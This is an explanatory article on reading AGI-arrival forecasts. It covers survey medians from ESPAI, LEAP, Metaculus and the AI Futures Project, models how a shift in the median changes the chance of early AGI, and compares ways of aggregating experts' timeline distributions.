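# How to read survey medians for the arrival of AGI, and how much a shift of a few years matters

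## What does a forecast of AGI's arrival date say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. Nobody knows whether or when it will arrive. For about a decade, researchers have been collecting estimates from AI experts, practised forecasters and the public. These estimates are usually reported as a single year, such as 2042 or 2050. That year is nearly always a median, meaning the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will exist by then.

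Late in 2026 the published medians ran from the late 2020s to 2050. A forecaster whose median is 2032 thinks AGI is about as likely to come by then as to come later or never, and she may well give the year 2032 itself only a one in twenty chance. Someone else's median of 2050 does not contradict hers in the way that two dates for the same eclipse would contradict each other, and AGI arriving in 2036 would not prove either of them wrong. Readers still tend to take the medians as rival predictions of one date, and much press coverage is written that way. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), for example, called 2027 a "prophesied AGI moment" and reported that the forecasters behind it had since pushed "the likely arrival of AGI" to between 2029 and 2032.

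### Who makes the forecasts

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team writes to every researcher it can reach who has published at certain leading AI venues (two in 2022, six since 2023), as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, 15% of those contacted. AI Impacts collected the latest round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian news site, reports that this round had 1,580 respondents after screening and a response rate of 10%. Most questions go to a random fraction of the respondents (between 5% and 50% in 2023), so most medians are based on fewer people than the total number of respondents.

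The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is newer and runs far more often. Every month the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and think-tank staff. It also asks the same questions of members of the public and superforecasters, who were selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The panel's current AGI figures come from its eighth wave, reported in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

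Users of the website Metaculus post probabilities on public questions and can revise them at any time, so its medians can change from day to day. Its main AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), had 1,741 forecasters in August 2025. Forecasters choose whether to take part, and 80,000 Hours suspects in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, its review of expert forecasts, that they are unusually interested in AI. The most recent value given here comes from a copy of the question that Longterm Wiki, a reference site, saved in March 2026.

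Every few months, several members of the AI Futures Project, the small research group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, each publish a personal forecast. They start from the output of a shared mathematical model and adjust it by judgement, without polling anyone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the newest forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. They wrote the update quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

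| Forecasters | Collected | What they forecast | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in ESPAI (Portfolio) | December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans | 2042 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
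| Metaculus users (Longterm Wiki) | March 2026 | One system that meets four conditions, including a two-hour Turing test and robotic skills | 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work, assuming no deliberate slowdown | No single year: 35–65% before 2028 |

Only the two LEAP rows concern the same event, and a question's wording alone can move a median a long way. But wording probably doesn't explain all of the difference between the medians. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, conclude that substantial disagreement remains even among people who share a definition and look at the same data. They also advise planners not to treat forecasts as point estimates. This is sound advice for forecasts on any subject, because a single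 number is a poor summary of what a forecaster believes.

### From a distribution to a year

Someone who thinks seriously about AGI's arrival spreads probability over many possible dates and keeps some back for "never". The whole set of probabilities is her timeline distribution. Suppose that at the end of 2026 an invented forecaster, Ruth, holds this one:

| AGI arrives | Probability | Cumulative probability by the end of the period |
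|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 10% | 10% |
| 2031–2035 | 25% | 35% |
| 2036–2040 | 15% | 50% |
| 2041–2050 | 20% | 70% |
| 2051–2070 | 20% | 90% |
| After 2070 | 5% | 95% |
| Never | 5% | |

The last column is a running total that gives the cumulative probability, the chance that AGI has arrived by a given year. The usual summaries come from this column. Ruth's median year is 2040, because that is when the total reaches 50%. Her 10% year is 2030 and her 90% year is 2070. If T is the year of arrival and F(t) is the probability that T is no later than t, the median is the earliest t at which F(t) is at least 0.5. The 10% and 90% years are defined the same way, using 0.1 and 0.9.

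Her mode, the single most probable year, falls earlier than her median. Dividing each period's probability by its length gives 5% for each year from 2031 to 2035, 2.5% for each year before them, 3% for each of the five years after them, and less for each year from then on. So without changing her beliefs, Ruth can truthfully answer "the early 2030s" if a journalist asks when AGI is most likely to arrive, and "2040" if a survey team asks for her median.

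This is roughly what happened with *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, one of its authors, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time of publication. The team kept the story in 2027 partly because that was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely. Other team members had later medians, and Alexander suggested that readers treat the scenario as something like an 80th-percentile fast case. Many readers still took the title as a prediction.

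Ruth's mode comes before her median because her distribution has a long tail of late dates. Nearly every AGI forecast has this shape, mainly because AGI cannot arrive before today but there is no limit on how late it could arrive. If AGI needs several advances in turn, delays can lengthen the tail, since a step expected to take three years can finish at most three years early but can overrun by thirty. In August 2025, Metaculus users had a median of July 2032, with a 25% date of November 2027 and a 75% date of December 2041. The quarter of the probability just before the median therefore covered less than five years, while the quarter just after it covered more than nine. They put 1.4% on dates beyond 2199.

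The tail is also why forecasters rarely report a mean. Averaging arrival dates requires a date for "never", and there isn't one. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short online note, describes placing "never" at infinity, which makes the mean infinite, or leaving it without a date, which makes the mean undefined. Any probability of "never" above zero is enough to cause this. Ruth could use some distant year instead, but her mean would then depend heavily on which year she chose. With her 5% chance of "never", changing that year from 2200 to 3000 moves the mean 40 years later (5% of 800) but leaves her median at 2040. The median depends only on the order of the dates, so it is enough to count "never" as late.

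People use the labels loosely. The 80,000 Hours review calls the Metaculus figure a "mean" in a graph caption and a "median" in the text. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a copy of the Metaculus question that shows an "expected" year of 2036, and "expected" usually refers to a mean. When someone gives an AGI date in conversation without naming the statistic, they probably mean the median, though one commenter on the online note reports thinking in modes, which gives an earlier date for the same beliefs.

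Another way to deal with "never" is to use a conditional median, which assumes that AGI arrives at all, or arrives before some stated date. If Ruth assumes arrival by 2070, she discards the last 10% of her distribution. Her median is then the point where her original cumulative probability reaches 45%, half of the remaining 90%, so it falls during 2039 instead of at the end of 2040. The gap is small because she discards little. LEAP's 2050 is also a conditional median, and the assumption matters more there. The panel's experts gave a median probability of 80% that the event would happen before 2100. An expert who answered both 80% and 2050 would put the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, so her unconditional median would be later than 2050.

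### Whose median?

So far there has been one forecaster. With several, the word "median" acquires two more meanings, and headlines seldom distinguish them.

Suppose Ruth has two colleagues, Sam and Tara. Sam's median year is 2032, and he puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2040 at 80%. Tara's median year is 2055, and she puts that chance at 35%. Ruth's median year is 2040, so she puts it at 50%. The median of these three individual medians is 2040. A pooled forecast combines all three people's forecasts into one timeline distribution, and one of several ways to do this is to average their probabilities for each year. The average probability of AGI by the end of 2040 is 55%, so the pooled forecast's median year is earlier than 2040. The two results differ because the median of medians depends only on Sam's year being earlier than Ruth's and Tara's being later, while the average also depends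 on how confident each person is.

Published forecasts include all three kinds. The AI Futures Project publishes personal distributions, so a median year from one of them is one person's median. When the Forecasting Research Institute writes that the "median expert" gives an 80% probability, it means that 80% was the middle of the experts' answers. ESPAI's headline years come from pooled forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, presents its results as "aggregate forecasts".

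A news report in Portfolio explains ESPAI's 2042 by saying that respondents had to estimate the year in which the probability reaches 50%, which would make 2042 a median of medians. But according to AI Impacts, respondents get one of two versions of such questions, and those with the fixed-years version are given a date and asked for a probability. They never name a 50% year, so someone has to fit a curve to their answers to get one, and 2042 depends partly on that fit.

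### Width and disagreement

A median also omits two kinds of spread, which are easy to confuse because people call both "uncertainty".

The width of a timeline distribution is usually given as the range from its 10% year to its 90% year. Ruth's runs from 2030 to 2070, a width of 40 years. Width can change a good deal while the median hardly moves. In the AI Futures Project's update of August 2026, Brendan Halstead considered when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's model gave him probabilities of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. The median falls before 2030 in both versions, but the 90% year moved from soon after the start of 2035 to a later, unstated date.

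Disagreement is how far forecasters differ from one another. Ten experts who all held Ruth's distribution would each be very unsure but would not disagree at all. If five other experts were certain of 2030 to within a year or two, and another five were just as certain of 2060, the two camps would be thirty years apart. Pooling either group of ten would produce a forecast spread over several decades, so a reader could not tell from the pooled curve alone which kind of group produced it. If the experts were asked individually for the chance of AGI by the end of 2035, everyone in the first group would answer 35%, while half of the second group would answer close to 100% and the other half close to zero.

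Real panels combine disagreement between researchers with each researcher's own uncertainty. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, as 80,000 Hours notes, some researchers gave dates within the next few years and others gave dates hundreds of years away, around a headline median of 2047. That spread shows how much the researchers disagreed, but only their individual distributions show how unsure each of them was.

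## How much does the chance of early AGI change when the median moves by a few years?

Ruth's median year is 2040. If she spreads her probability evenly within each period of her table, she gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving within five years, by the end of 2031. New evidence that moved her median to 2043 would probably lower that 15% too. The size of the drop would depend on how far away her median was at first and how she spread the rest of her probability. For a distribution of fairly typical width, moving the median three years later lowers the five-year chance by about two percentage points if the median starts twenty years away, and by about fifteen points if it starts five years away.

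Those figures come from a simple, illustrative model of the time until AGI arrives. The model makes the arithmetic easy to check, but it isn't anyone's actual forecast.

### A model of the wait

The model counts years from the day of the forecast instead of using calendar dates. At the end of 2026, Ruth's 10% year is 4 years away, her median is 14 years away and her 90% year is 44 years away. The gaps on either side of the median are 10 and 30 years, but the ratios are nearly equal, because 14 is 3.5 times 4 and 44 is 3.1 times 14. A lognormal distribution makes these two ratios exactly equal, puts no probability on the past and has a long tail of late dates, so it is a reasonable first model of a timeline.

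Let T now stand for the wait in years. T is lognormal if its natural logarithm, ln T, follows the normal bell curve. The chance that AGI arrives within t years is then

P(T ≤ t) = Φ(z), where z = (ln t − ln m) / s

Here t is the horizon, such as five years, m is the median wait, and the log-spread s is the standard deviation of ln T. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, so Φ(−1.28) is 10%, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1.28) is 90%. When the horizon equals the median, z is zero and the chance is 50%. For shorter horizons, z is negative and the chance is below 50%.

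With a median wait of 20 years and a log-spread of 1.2, the z-score for AGI arriving within five years is (ln 5 − ln 20) / 1.2 = −1.386 / 1.2 = −1.155. The chance of arrival by then is Φ(−1.155), or 12.4%.

The 10% point is the median wait divided by e^(1.28s), and the 90% point is the median wait multiplied by the same factor. For s = 1.2 the factor is about 4.65, so with a median wait of 20 years, the 10% point is 4.3 years and the 90% point is 93 years.

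In this model AGI always arrives eventually, because P approaches 100% as t grows. A forecaster who sees a 5% chance that AGI never arrives can treat m as the median conditional on arrival and multiply every probability by 0.95, which lowers 12.4% to 11.8%. This correction is usually small for near-term questions.

### What published forecasts imply about the width

Any two points on a forecast are enough to calculate s. If the forecast gives one probability at t₁ years and a higher one at t₂ years, and z₁ and z₂ are the matching points on the bell curve, then

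s = ln(t₂/t₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

For instance, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, based on ESPAI's 2023 round. Those dates are 4 and 24 years after 2023. The natural logarithm of 24/4 is 1.79, and dividing that by 1.28 gives an s of 1.4.

A personal forecast gives a smaller s. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecasts when AI will be able to automate AI research and development completely. At the start of 2025, the forecast was about 25% by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. Those waits of 4 and 8 years imply an s of 1.0.

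| Forecast | Points used | Implied s |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, August 2025 | 25% at 2.3 years, 75% at 16.3 | 1.5 |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2023 | 10% at 4 years, 50% at 24 | 1.4 |
| Redwood Research, start of 2025 | 25% at 4 years, 50% at 8 | 1.0 |
| LEAP experts, 2026, assuming arrival before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 25% at 13 years, 75% at 39 | 0.8 |
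| The same experts without that assumption | 20% at 13 years, 60% at 39 | 1.0 |

LEAP's experts look the most confident partly because their forecast assumes arrival before 2100, which removes the late tail. The last row corrects for this by multiplying each probability by the 80% chance they gave to arrival before 2100. This correction is approximate because it treats the medians of separate questions as if they were one person's answers. The two widest forecasts in the table both combine many people's views, and disagreement among those people makes a combined forecast wider.

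A log-spread of 1.2 is near the middle of these values, and the examples below use it unless they give another. But no single s fits every part of a real forecast. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that in 2021 Eli Lifland roughly accepted a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The first two figures imply an s of about 0.8 and the last two imply about 1.6, so his forecast had a much longer late tail than a lognormal curve fitted to the early years.

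### Three years far away and three years close by

The numbers below show how the five-year chance changes when the median moves three years later and s stays at 1.2. The decimals let readers check the sums, though no real forecast is that precise.

| Median wait | Five-year chance before | Five-year chance after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 to 23 years | 12.4% | 10.2% | 2.2 |
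| From 10 to 13 years | 28.2% | 21.3% | 6.9 |
| From 5 to 8 years | 50.0% | 34.8% | 15.2 |

The pattern doesn't depend on the exact width. With s = 0.8 the three falls are about 1, 8 and 22 points, and with s = 1.5 they are about 2, 6 and 12.

A little calculus explains it. The median m affects P only through z, and z changes by −1/(s·m) for each small unit of change in m. The rate at which Φ(z) changes with z is φ(z), the height of the bell curve at z, which equals e^(−z²/2)/√(2π). Multiplying the two rates gives the sensitivity of the near-term probability to the median:

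dP/dm = −φ(z) / (s·m)

The minus sign means that a later median lowers the chance. For a median of 20 years, φ(−1.155) is 0.205, and dividing by 1.2 × 20 gives 0.0085, so the five-year chance falls by about 0.85 percentage points per year of delay. The same calculation gives 2.8 points per year for a median of 10 years and 6.6 for a median of 5. These rates hold only for small changes in the median. For a three-year delay from a median of 5, multiplying 6.6 by three gives a fall of nearly 20 points, but the table shows 15, because each further year of delay lowers the chance by less.

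Adding a year to the median therefore lowers the chance of AGI within five years by almost eight times as much when the median is 5 years as when it is 20. An extra year is a smaller fraction of a long wait than of a short one, which is why m is in the denominator. With a distant median, the five-year mark also falls far out in the early tail of the bell curve, where the curve is low and a delay removes little probability.

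Measuring the change in the median as a percentage removes the first reason. Increasing the median by 15% lowers the five-year chance by 2.2 percentage points when the median starts at 20 years, 3.8 when it starts at 10 and 4.6 when it starts at 5. The effect still varies, but the largest is now only about twice the smallest. In the model, P depends on the horizon and the median only through the ratio t/m, so a given percentage change in the median has the same effect whenever the horizon is the same fraction of the starting median. For example, going from 20 to 23 years changes the five-year chance by exactly as much as going from 10 to 11.5 years changes the two-and-a-half-year chance.

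A better way to compare shifts in forecasts is to divide the change in the median by the wait that remained. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both moved by about a year and a half. Measured from April 2026, Kokotajlo's remaining wait fell by about 40% and Lifland's by a little over a quarter. The same shift would shorten the 24-year wait of LEAP's experts by only 6%.

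The ratio rule also works in reverse, from a change in the chance to a change in the median. A later Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, raised its estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. If s stayed at about 1.0, a rise of that size would require the median wait to shrink by almost 40%, whatever the horizon. That would be nearly four years for someone whose median was ten years away, and less than two for someone whose median was four years away.

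### The same median with a different width

Now hold the median at 20 years and vary s instead.

| Log-spread s | 10% to 90% range | Five-year chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 to 43 years | 1.0% |
| 1.2 | 4 to 93 years | 12.4% |
| 1.8 | 2 to 201 years | 22.1% |

At the end of 2026, all three forecasters have a median of 2046. But one gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, while another gives it more than 20%, about twenty times as high.

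The median would have to move a long way to have the same effect as this. With s fixed at 1.2, the median wait would have to be 80 years to lower the five-year chance to 1%, and about 12.6 years to raise it to 22%. The lowest and highest values of s in the table fall outside the range implied by the published forecasts above, so the twentyfold difference is an extreme case. Values of 0.8 and 1.5, which do come from published forecasts, still give chances of 4% and 18%.

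Widening a forecast while keeping its median fixed makes both very early and very late arrival more likely. The chance of arrival within 20 years stays at 50%, but the chance within 40 years falls from 88% at s = 0.6 to 65% at s = 1.8. A forecaster with a wide distribution may therefore seem to expect AGI soon if people know only her near-term figure, or seem sceptical if they know only her figure for 2066.

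A small increase in width can offset the effect of a later median on the near-term chance of AGI. Suppose a forecaster's median moves from 20 to 23 years while her s rises from 1.2 to 1.3. Her five-year chance barely changes, from 12.4% to 12.0%. If s rose to 1.4 instead, her five-year chance would rise to nearly 14%. Differences in s of this size are well within the scatter of the published values, so a reader who knows only that a median moved from 20 to 23 years can't tell whether the near-term chance rose or fell.

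### Do other models give the same answers?

The lognormal curve is only one choice. A simpler model gives AGI the same chance of arriving in every year, provided it has not arrived already. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson that starts from this idea and treats each calendar year as one trial. If the median wait is m years, the chance of no AGI halves every m years, so

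P(T ≤ t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

In the constant-chance model, a median of 20 years corresponds to a yearly chance of 3.4% and a five-year chance of 15.9%. With a median of 23 years, the five-year chance is 14.0%. These results are close to the lognormal ones because the two models have almost the same width. In the constant-chance model, the 90% point is always about 22 times as far away as the 10% point, and a lognormal curve with s = 1.2 has nearly the same ratio. The models differ much more over very short horizons. For a median of 20 years, the chance of AGI in the first year is 3.4% in the constant-chance model and only 0.6% in the lognormal model.

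Epoch AI notes that Davidson lists the constant chance as a weakness of his framework, and he thinks its near-term predictions are too high because it ignores how far the AI of the time was from AGI. But a constant yearly chance could also be too low. When he counted each calendar year as a trial, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4%. It rose to 15% when he instead counted each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. Spending on computing has grown quickly, so a constant chance per unit of computing power means the yearly chance rises while the growth lasts.

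Davidson starts with a guess at the yearly chance of AGI and lowers it after every year without AGI. In one of Epoch AI's examples, someone begins with a chance of 1 in 100 and revises it to 1 in 200 after a hundred years without success. Under the same rule, a forecaster who now gives next year a chance of 1 in 21 will give the following year 1 in 22 if AGI fails to arrive. Her chance of no AGI in five years is 20/21 × 21/22 × 22/23 × 23/24 × 24/25. Everything cancels except 20/25, so her chance of AGI within five years is 20%, and her median is 20 years. For a median of m years, the chance of AGI within t years is P(T ≤ t) = t/(t + m). Her five-year chance is higher than the 15.9% that comes from a known yearly chance with the same median, because someone unsure of the rate has to allow both that it is high and AGI is close, and that it is low and AGI is centuries off. Her 10% to 90% range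 runs from 2 to 180 years. Uncertainty about the rate widens the distribution, which again raises the near-term chance without changing the median.

All of these models stretch the whole distribution when the median moves, so a 15% longer median wait makes every other wait 15% longer. The alternative is to slide the distribution along the calendar without changing its shape. If everything happens three years later, the new chance of AGI within five years equals the old chance of AGI within two. The last row of this table slides the lognormal curve with s = 1.2.

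| How the five-year chance changes | Median from 20 to 23 years | From 10 to 13 | From 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, stretched | 12% to 10% | 28% to 21% | 50% to 35% |
| Known constant yearly chance | 16% to 14% | 29% to 23% | 50% to 35% |
| Uncertain yearly chance | 20% to 18% | 33% to 28% | 50% to 38% |
| Lognormal, slid | 12% to 3% | 28% to 9% | 50% to 22% |

In every row, moving the median three years later lowers the chance of early AGI by more percentage points when the median is close. The claim that three years hardly matter when the median is distant is less secure, because it holds in the three rows that stretch the distribution but fails when the distribution slides. Even with a median 20 years away, sliding removes nearly ten points from the five-year chance, which is more than three-quarters of it. Proportional change in the median also stops being a useful guide, because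 the loss then depends on how much probability the forecaster had placed on years three to five.

Sliding the distribution three years later is an extreme revision, however, because it leaves no chance of AGI in the next three years. That makes sense for little besides a delay that is certain, such as a moratorium that everyone expects to hold. Sliding it earlier makes even less sense, since part of it ends up in the past. The AI Futures Project described something much closer to stretching when a reader asked how a year of new data would change its uncertainty. The group replied that if timelines lengthened, it might become less confident, because the uncertainty would spread over more years in the late tail.

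In 2021, Lifland's median was 2060, and he gave a bit over 10% by 2036. By July 2022, his median was about 2050, and he gave about 20% by 2036. Shortening the median wait of a lognormal curve with s = 0.8 from 40 to 28 years raises the chance by 2036 from 11% to 19%, close to the figures he gave. Sliding the 2021 curve ten years earlier would have raised it to 28%.

The forecast from Redwood Research moved differently. After GPT-5 came out in 2025, the author cut the chance of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, but cut the chance by the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%. If a lognormal curve fitted to the old figures is stretched until it gives 45% by 2033, it gives 21% by 2029. Moving the same curve one year later also gives 45% by 2033, but 17% by 2029, which is closer to the author's 15%. Either way, the median moves by only about a year, while the author's estimate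 for 2029 fell by two-fifths.

The revision took this shape because the author's reasons mostly concerned the next few years. AI progress in 2025 had been steady, without the very large jumps the fastest scenarios needed, and AI seemed unlikely to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. The author also saw a reasonable case that the year's results should raise the chance of AGI by 2033, since they made the existing trend look more dependable, but thought the other evidence outweighed it. Evidence against the fastest scenarios can remove a large share of the probability of AGI in the next few years while barely moving the median.

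Two forecasts with the same median can give different chances of early AGI if one is wider than the other. This is true whether forecasters stretch or slide their distributions when the median moves. Anyone who wants to know the chance of AGI within five years therefore needs a number besides the median, either the width or, better, the five-year probability itself.

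## How are many experts' answers turned into one median year?

In ESPAI's 2023 round, 1,714 researchers answered the question about HLMI. The survey team fitted a curve to each researcher's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%, which was 2047.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski (2024) tried alternative choices for these steps on the 2023 data. The choice of curve made almost no difference to the combined forecast. The method of combining the curves changed the early and late parts of the forecast a good deal, but hardly moved the 50% year. His own 50% year was nevertheless 2073, mainly because he also merged the answers about HLMI with the answers to a second question.

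### From three answers to a curve

Every respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them say how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both groups type their answers into text boxes and never see the curve that the team later fits to those answers.

The curves let the team combine the two groups' answers. They also make different rounds comparable, since "within 20 years" meant by 2036 in the first survey and by 2043 in the third.

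*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* used the gamma distribution, which resembles the lognormal in starting at zero and having a long tail of late dates. Its density at a wait of t years is proportional to

t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ)

The team can adjust only two numbers, the shape k and the scale θ. Changing θ multiplies every date by the same factor, so the ratios between a curve's 10%, 50% and 90% dates depend on k alone.

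A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always match three answers exactly. Among respondents who named dates for HLMI, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. If one person gave these answers, her 50% date would be four times as far away as her 10% date, which requires a k of about 1.5. That k puts the 90% date about 2.6 times as far away as the 50% date, at a little over 52 years, which is close to her answer of 50. But if she had answered 100, the only gamma curve through her first two answers would give less than a 1% chance of HLMI taking more than 100 years, whereas her own answer implies 10%.

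The team therefore needed a rule for choosing among imperfect fits, known as a loss function. It used the squared error, which adds up (p − q)² over the three points, where p is the respondent's probability and q is the curve's. Adamczewski objects that this rule treats a gap of a few points the same near 50% as near 100%. One respondent gave 90% within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That gap adds about 0.01 to the squared error, the same as when a curve gives 60% where the respondent said 50%. But it raises the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1, which makes a respondent with real doubt look almost certain.

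He prefers the log loss, which adds up −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)] over the same points. With this measure, the error at 150 years adds more than twenty times as much loss, relative to a perfect fit, as the error at 50%. He informally estimates that using squared error produced extremely poor fits for over 15% of the data. When a gamma curve fitted someone's three dates badly, it missed the 10% or the 90% answer, never the 50% one.

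Adamczewski's combined forecast hardly changed when he switched to the log loss, or when he replaced the gamma with other standard families or with "flexible" curves of his own design that pass through all three points. The flexible curves are proprietary, but they changed the forecast so little that readers don't have to trust them. He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, though he notes that most of the gamma fits were acceptable. For the 50% year, it probably also helps that the curves that fit badly still roughly matched the 50% answers.

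A bigger assumption is that the curve can continue past a respondent's last answer. Lognormal and gamma curves both eventually reach 100%, and trying other curves doesn't test the assumption if they have to reach 100% too. The assumption matters more for FAOL, ESPAI's question about automating every occupation, because at least half of the respondents who gave probabilities put the chance within 50 years at 10% or less. Their 50% years fall past their last answer and come entirely from the shape of the curve.

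### Four ways to combine forecasts

ESPAI's team combines the curves by averaging the probabilities at each date. If F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on are the chances that n respondents give to arrival by year t, the combined forecast is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

This calculation combined the forecasts of Ruth, Sam and Tara into a 55% chance of AGI by the end of 2040. The result is the chance someone would give if she planned to pick a respondent at random and adopt that person's forecast. The calculation suits a reader who has no reason to trust one respondent more than another.

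Sarma and colleagues call 2047 "a median estimate", but it is the median year of this averaged curve and not a median of medians.

Averaging is only one way to combine forecasts. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AGI by some date at 2%, 5% and 50%. The mean is 19% and the median is 5%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). Here the odds are 0.020, 0.053 and 1. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product, about 0.102, which converts back to a probability of 0.102/1.102, or about 9%.

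Changing one forecaster's answer shows how the methods differ.

| Three forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5%, 50% | 19% | 5% | 9% |
| 2%, 5%, 90% | 32% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.02%, 5%, 50% | 18% | 5% | 2% |
| 0%, 5%, 50% | 18% | 5% | 0% |

The median stays at 5% throughout because the middle forecast doesn't change. The mean rises a lot when the highest forecast rises, but barely falls when the lowest drops from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000. The geometric mean of odds responds to both changes. Adamczewski finds this appealing in theory, but only if the most extreme forecasts can be taken at face value, and they may just be overconfident.

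The last row shows why he couldn't use it for ESPAI. A single answer of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the whole product zero. A single answer of 100% has infinite odds, which makes the result 100%. If both occur, the result is undefined. Such answers are common in the survey. At least half of the respondents who gave probabilities for FAOL put the chance within ten years at 0%. Many of the fitted curves also come so close to 0 or 1 that a computer treats them as exactly 0 or 1.

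One way to avoid this is to cap extreme forecasts before combining them. If the 2% and 5% in the first row both become 10%, the geometric mean of odds is 18.8%, almost the same as the ordinary mean. Adamczewski similarly found that the ordinary mean of the survey data looked roughly like a geometric mean of odds with every forecast capped at 10% and 90%. He considers that a severe cap, since respondents were asked for their 10% and 90% dates. He doesn't recommend capping for headline results, because they would depend heavily on where the cap is.

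The fourth method averages years instead of probabilities, but very late dates distort this mean too. For a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310 years. For a 90% chance, the median was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000 years.

The median of the years avoids this problem, and it gives the same combined curve as the median of the probabilities. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but hadn't written down a proof. The main idea is short. A forecaster gives at least a 50% chance by 2040 exactly when her 50% year is 2040 or earlier. So at least half of the forecasters give 50% or more by 2040 exactly when at least half of their 50% years fall by then, and the same is true of any other probability and date. (With an even number of forecasters, this also needs a consistent rule for choosing between the middle two.)

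The 50% year of a median-based curve is a median of medians, the middle value of the experts' own median years. In 2026, the forecasting group Sentinel published its five forecasters' median years for the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The years were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, so the median of medians was 2031.

### Mean or median?

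The mean probability of AGI arriving early is usually higher than the median. Most respondents give a low probability for the next few years, but a minority give high ones, which raise the mean. Low answers can't fully offset them because a probability can't go below zero. Among respondents who gave probabilities for HLMI within ten years, the mean was 18% and the median was 10%. For FAOL within 20 years, the mean was 12% and the median was 2%.

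At late dates the mean falls below the median instead. Most respondents then give probabilities close to 100%, but a minority of doubters pull the mean down. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations in the survey. A median-based curve starts lower than a mean-based one and finishes higher, so it spreads its probability over a narrower range of years.

Part of the width of the mean-based curve comes from disagreement between respondents. Whether a combined forecast should include that disagreement depends on why they disagree. If the minority who expect HLMI soon know something that the others don't, the mean gives their view some weight, while the median may give it none. If that minority is careless or overconfident, the median prevents their answers from moving the result.

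The median is a poor summary when opinion splits into two camps. Suppose three of five forecasters say 5% and the other two say 95%. The median is 5% and the mean is 41%. If one forecaster switches from 5% to 95%, the median jumps to 95%, while the mean rises only to 59%. Forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL) come close to this pattern. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%.

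He chose the median for his own headline forecast only because it gives the same answer for years and for probabilities. He calls the mean a reasonable option and rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low", so his figures shouldn't be read as correcting a mistake.

### From 2047 to 2073

Adamczewski reports the years in which each combined forecast reaches 20%, 50% and 80%.

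| Forecast from the 2023 data | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The paper on the 2023 survey gives 2116 as the 50% year for FAOL, slightly later than the 2110 in his table.

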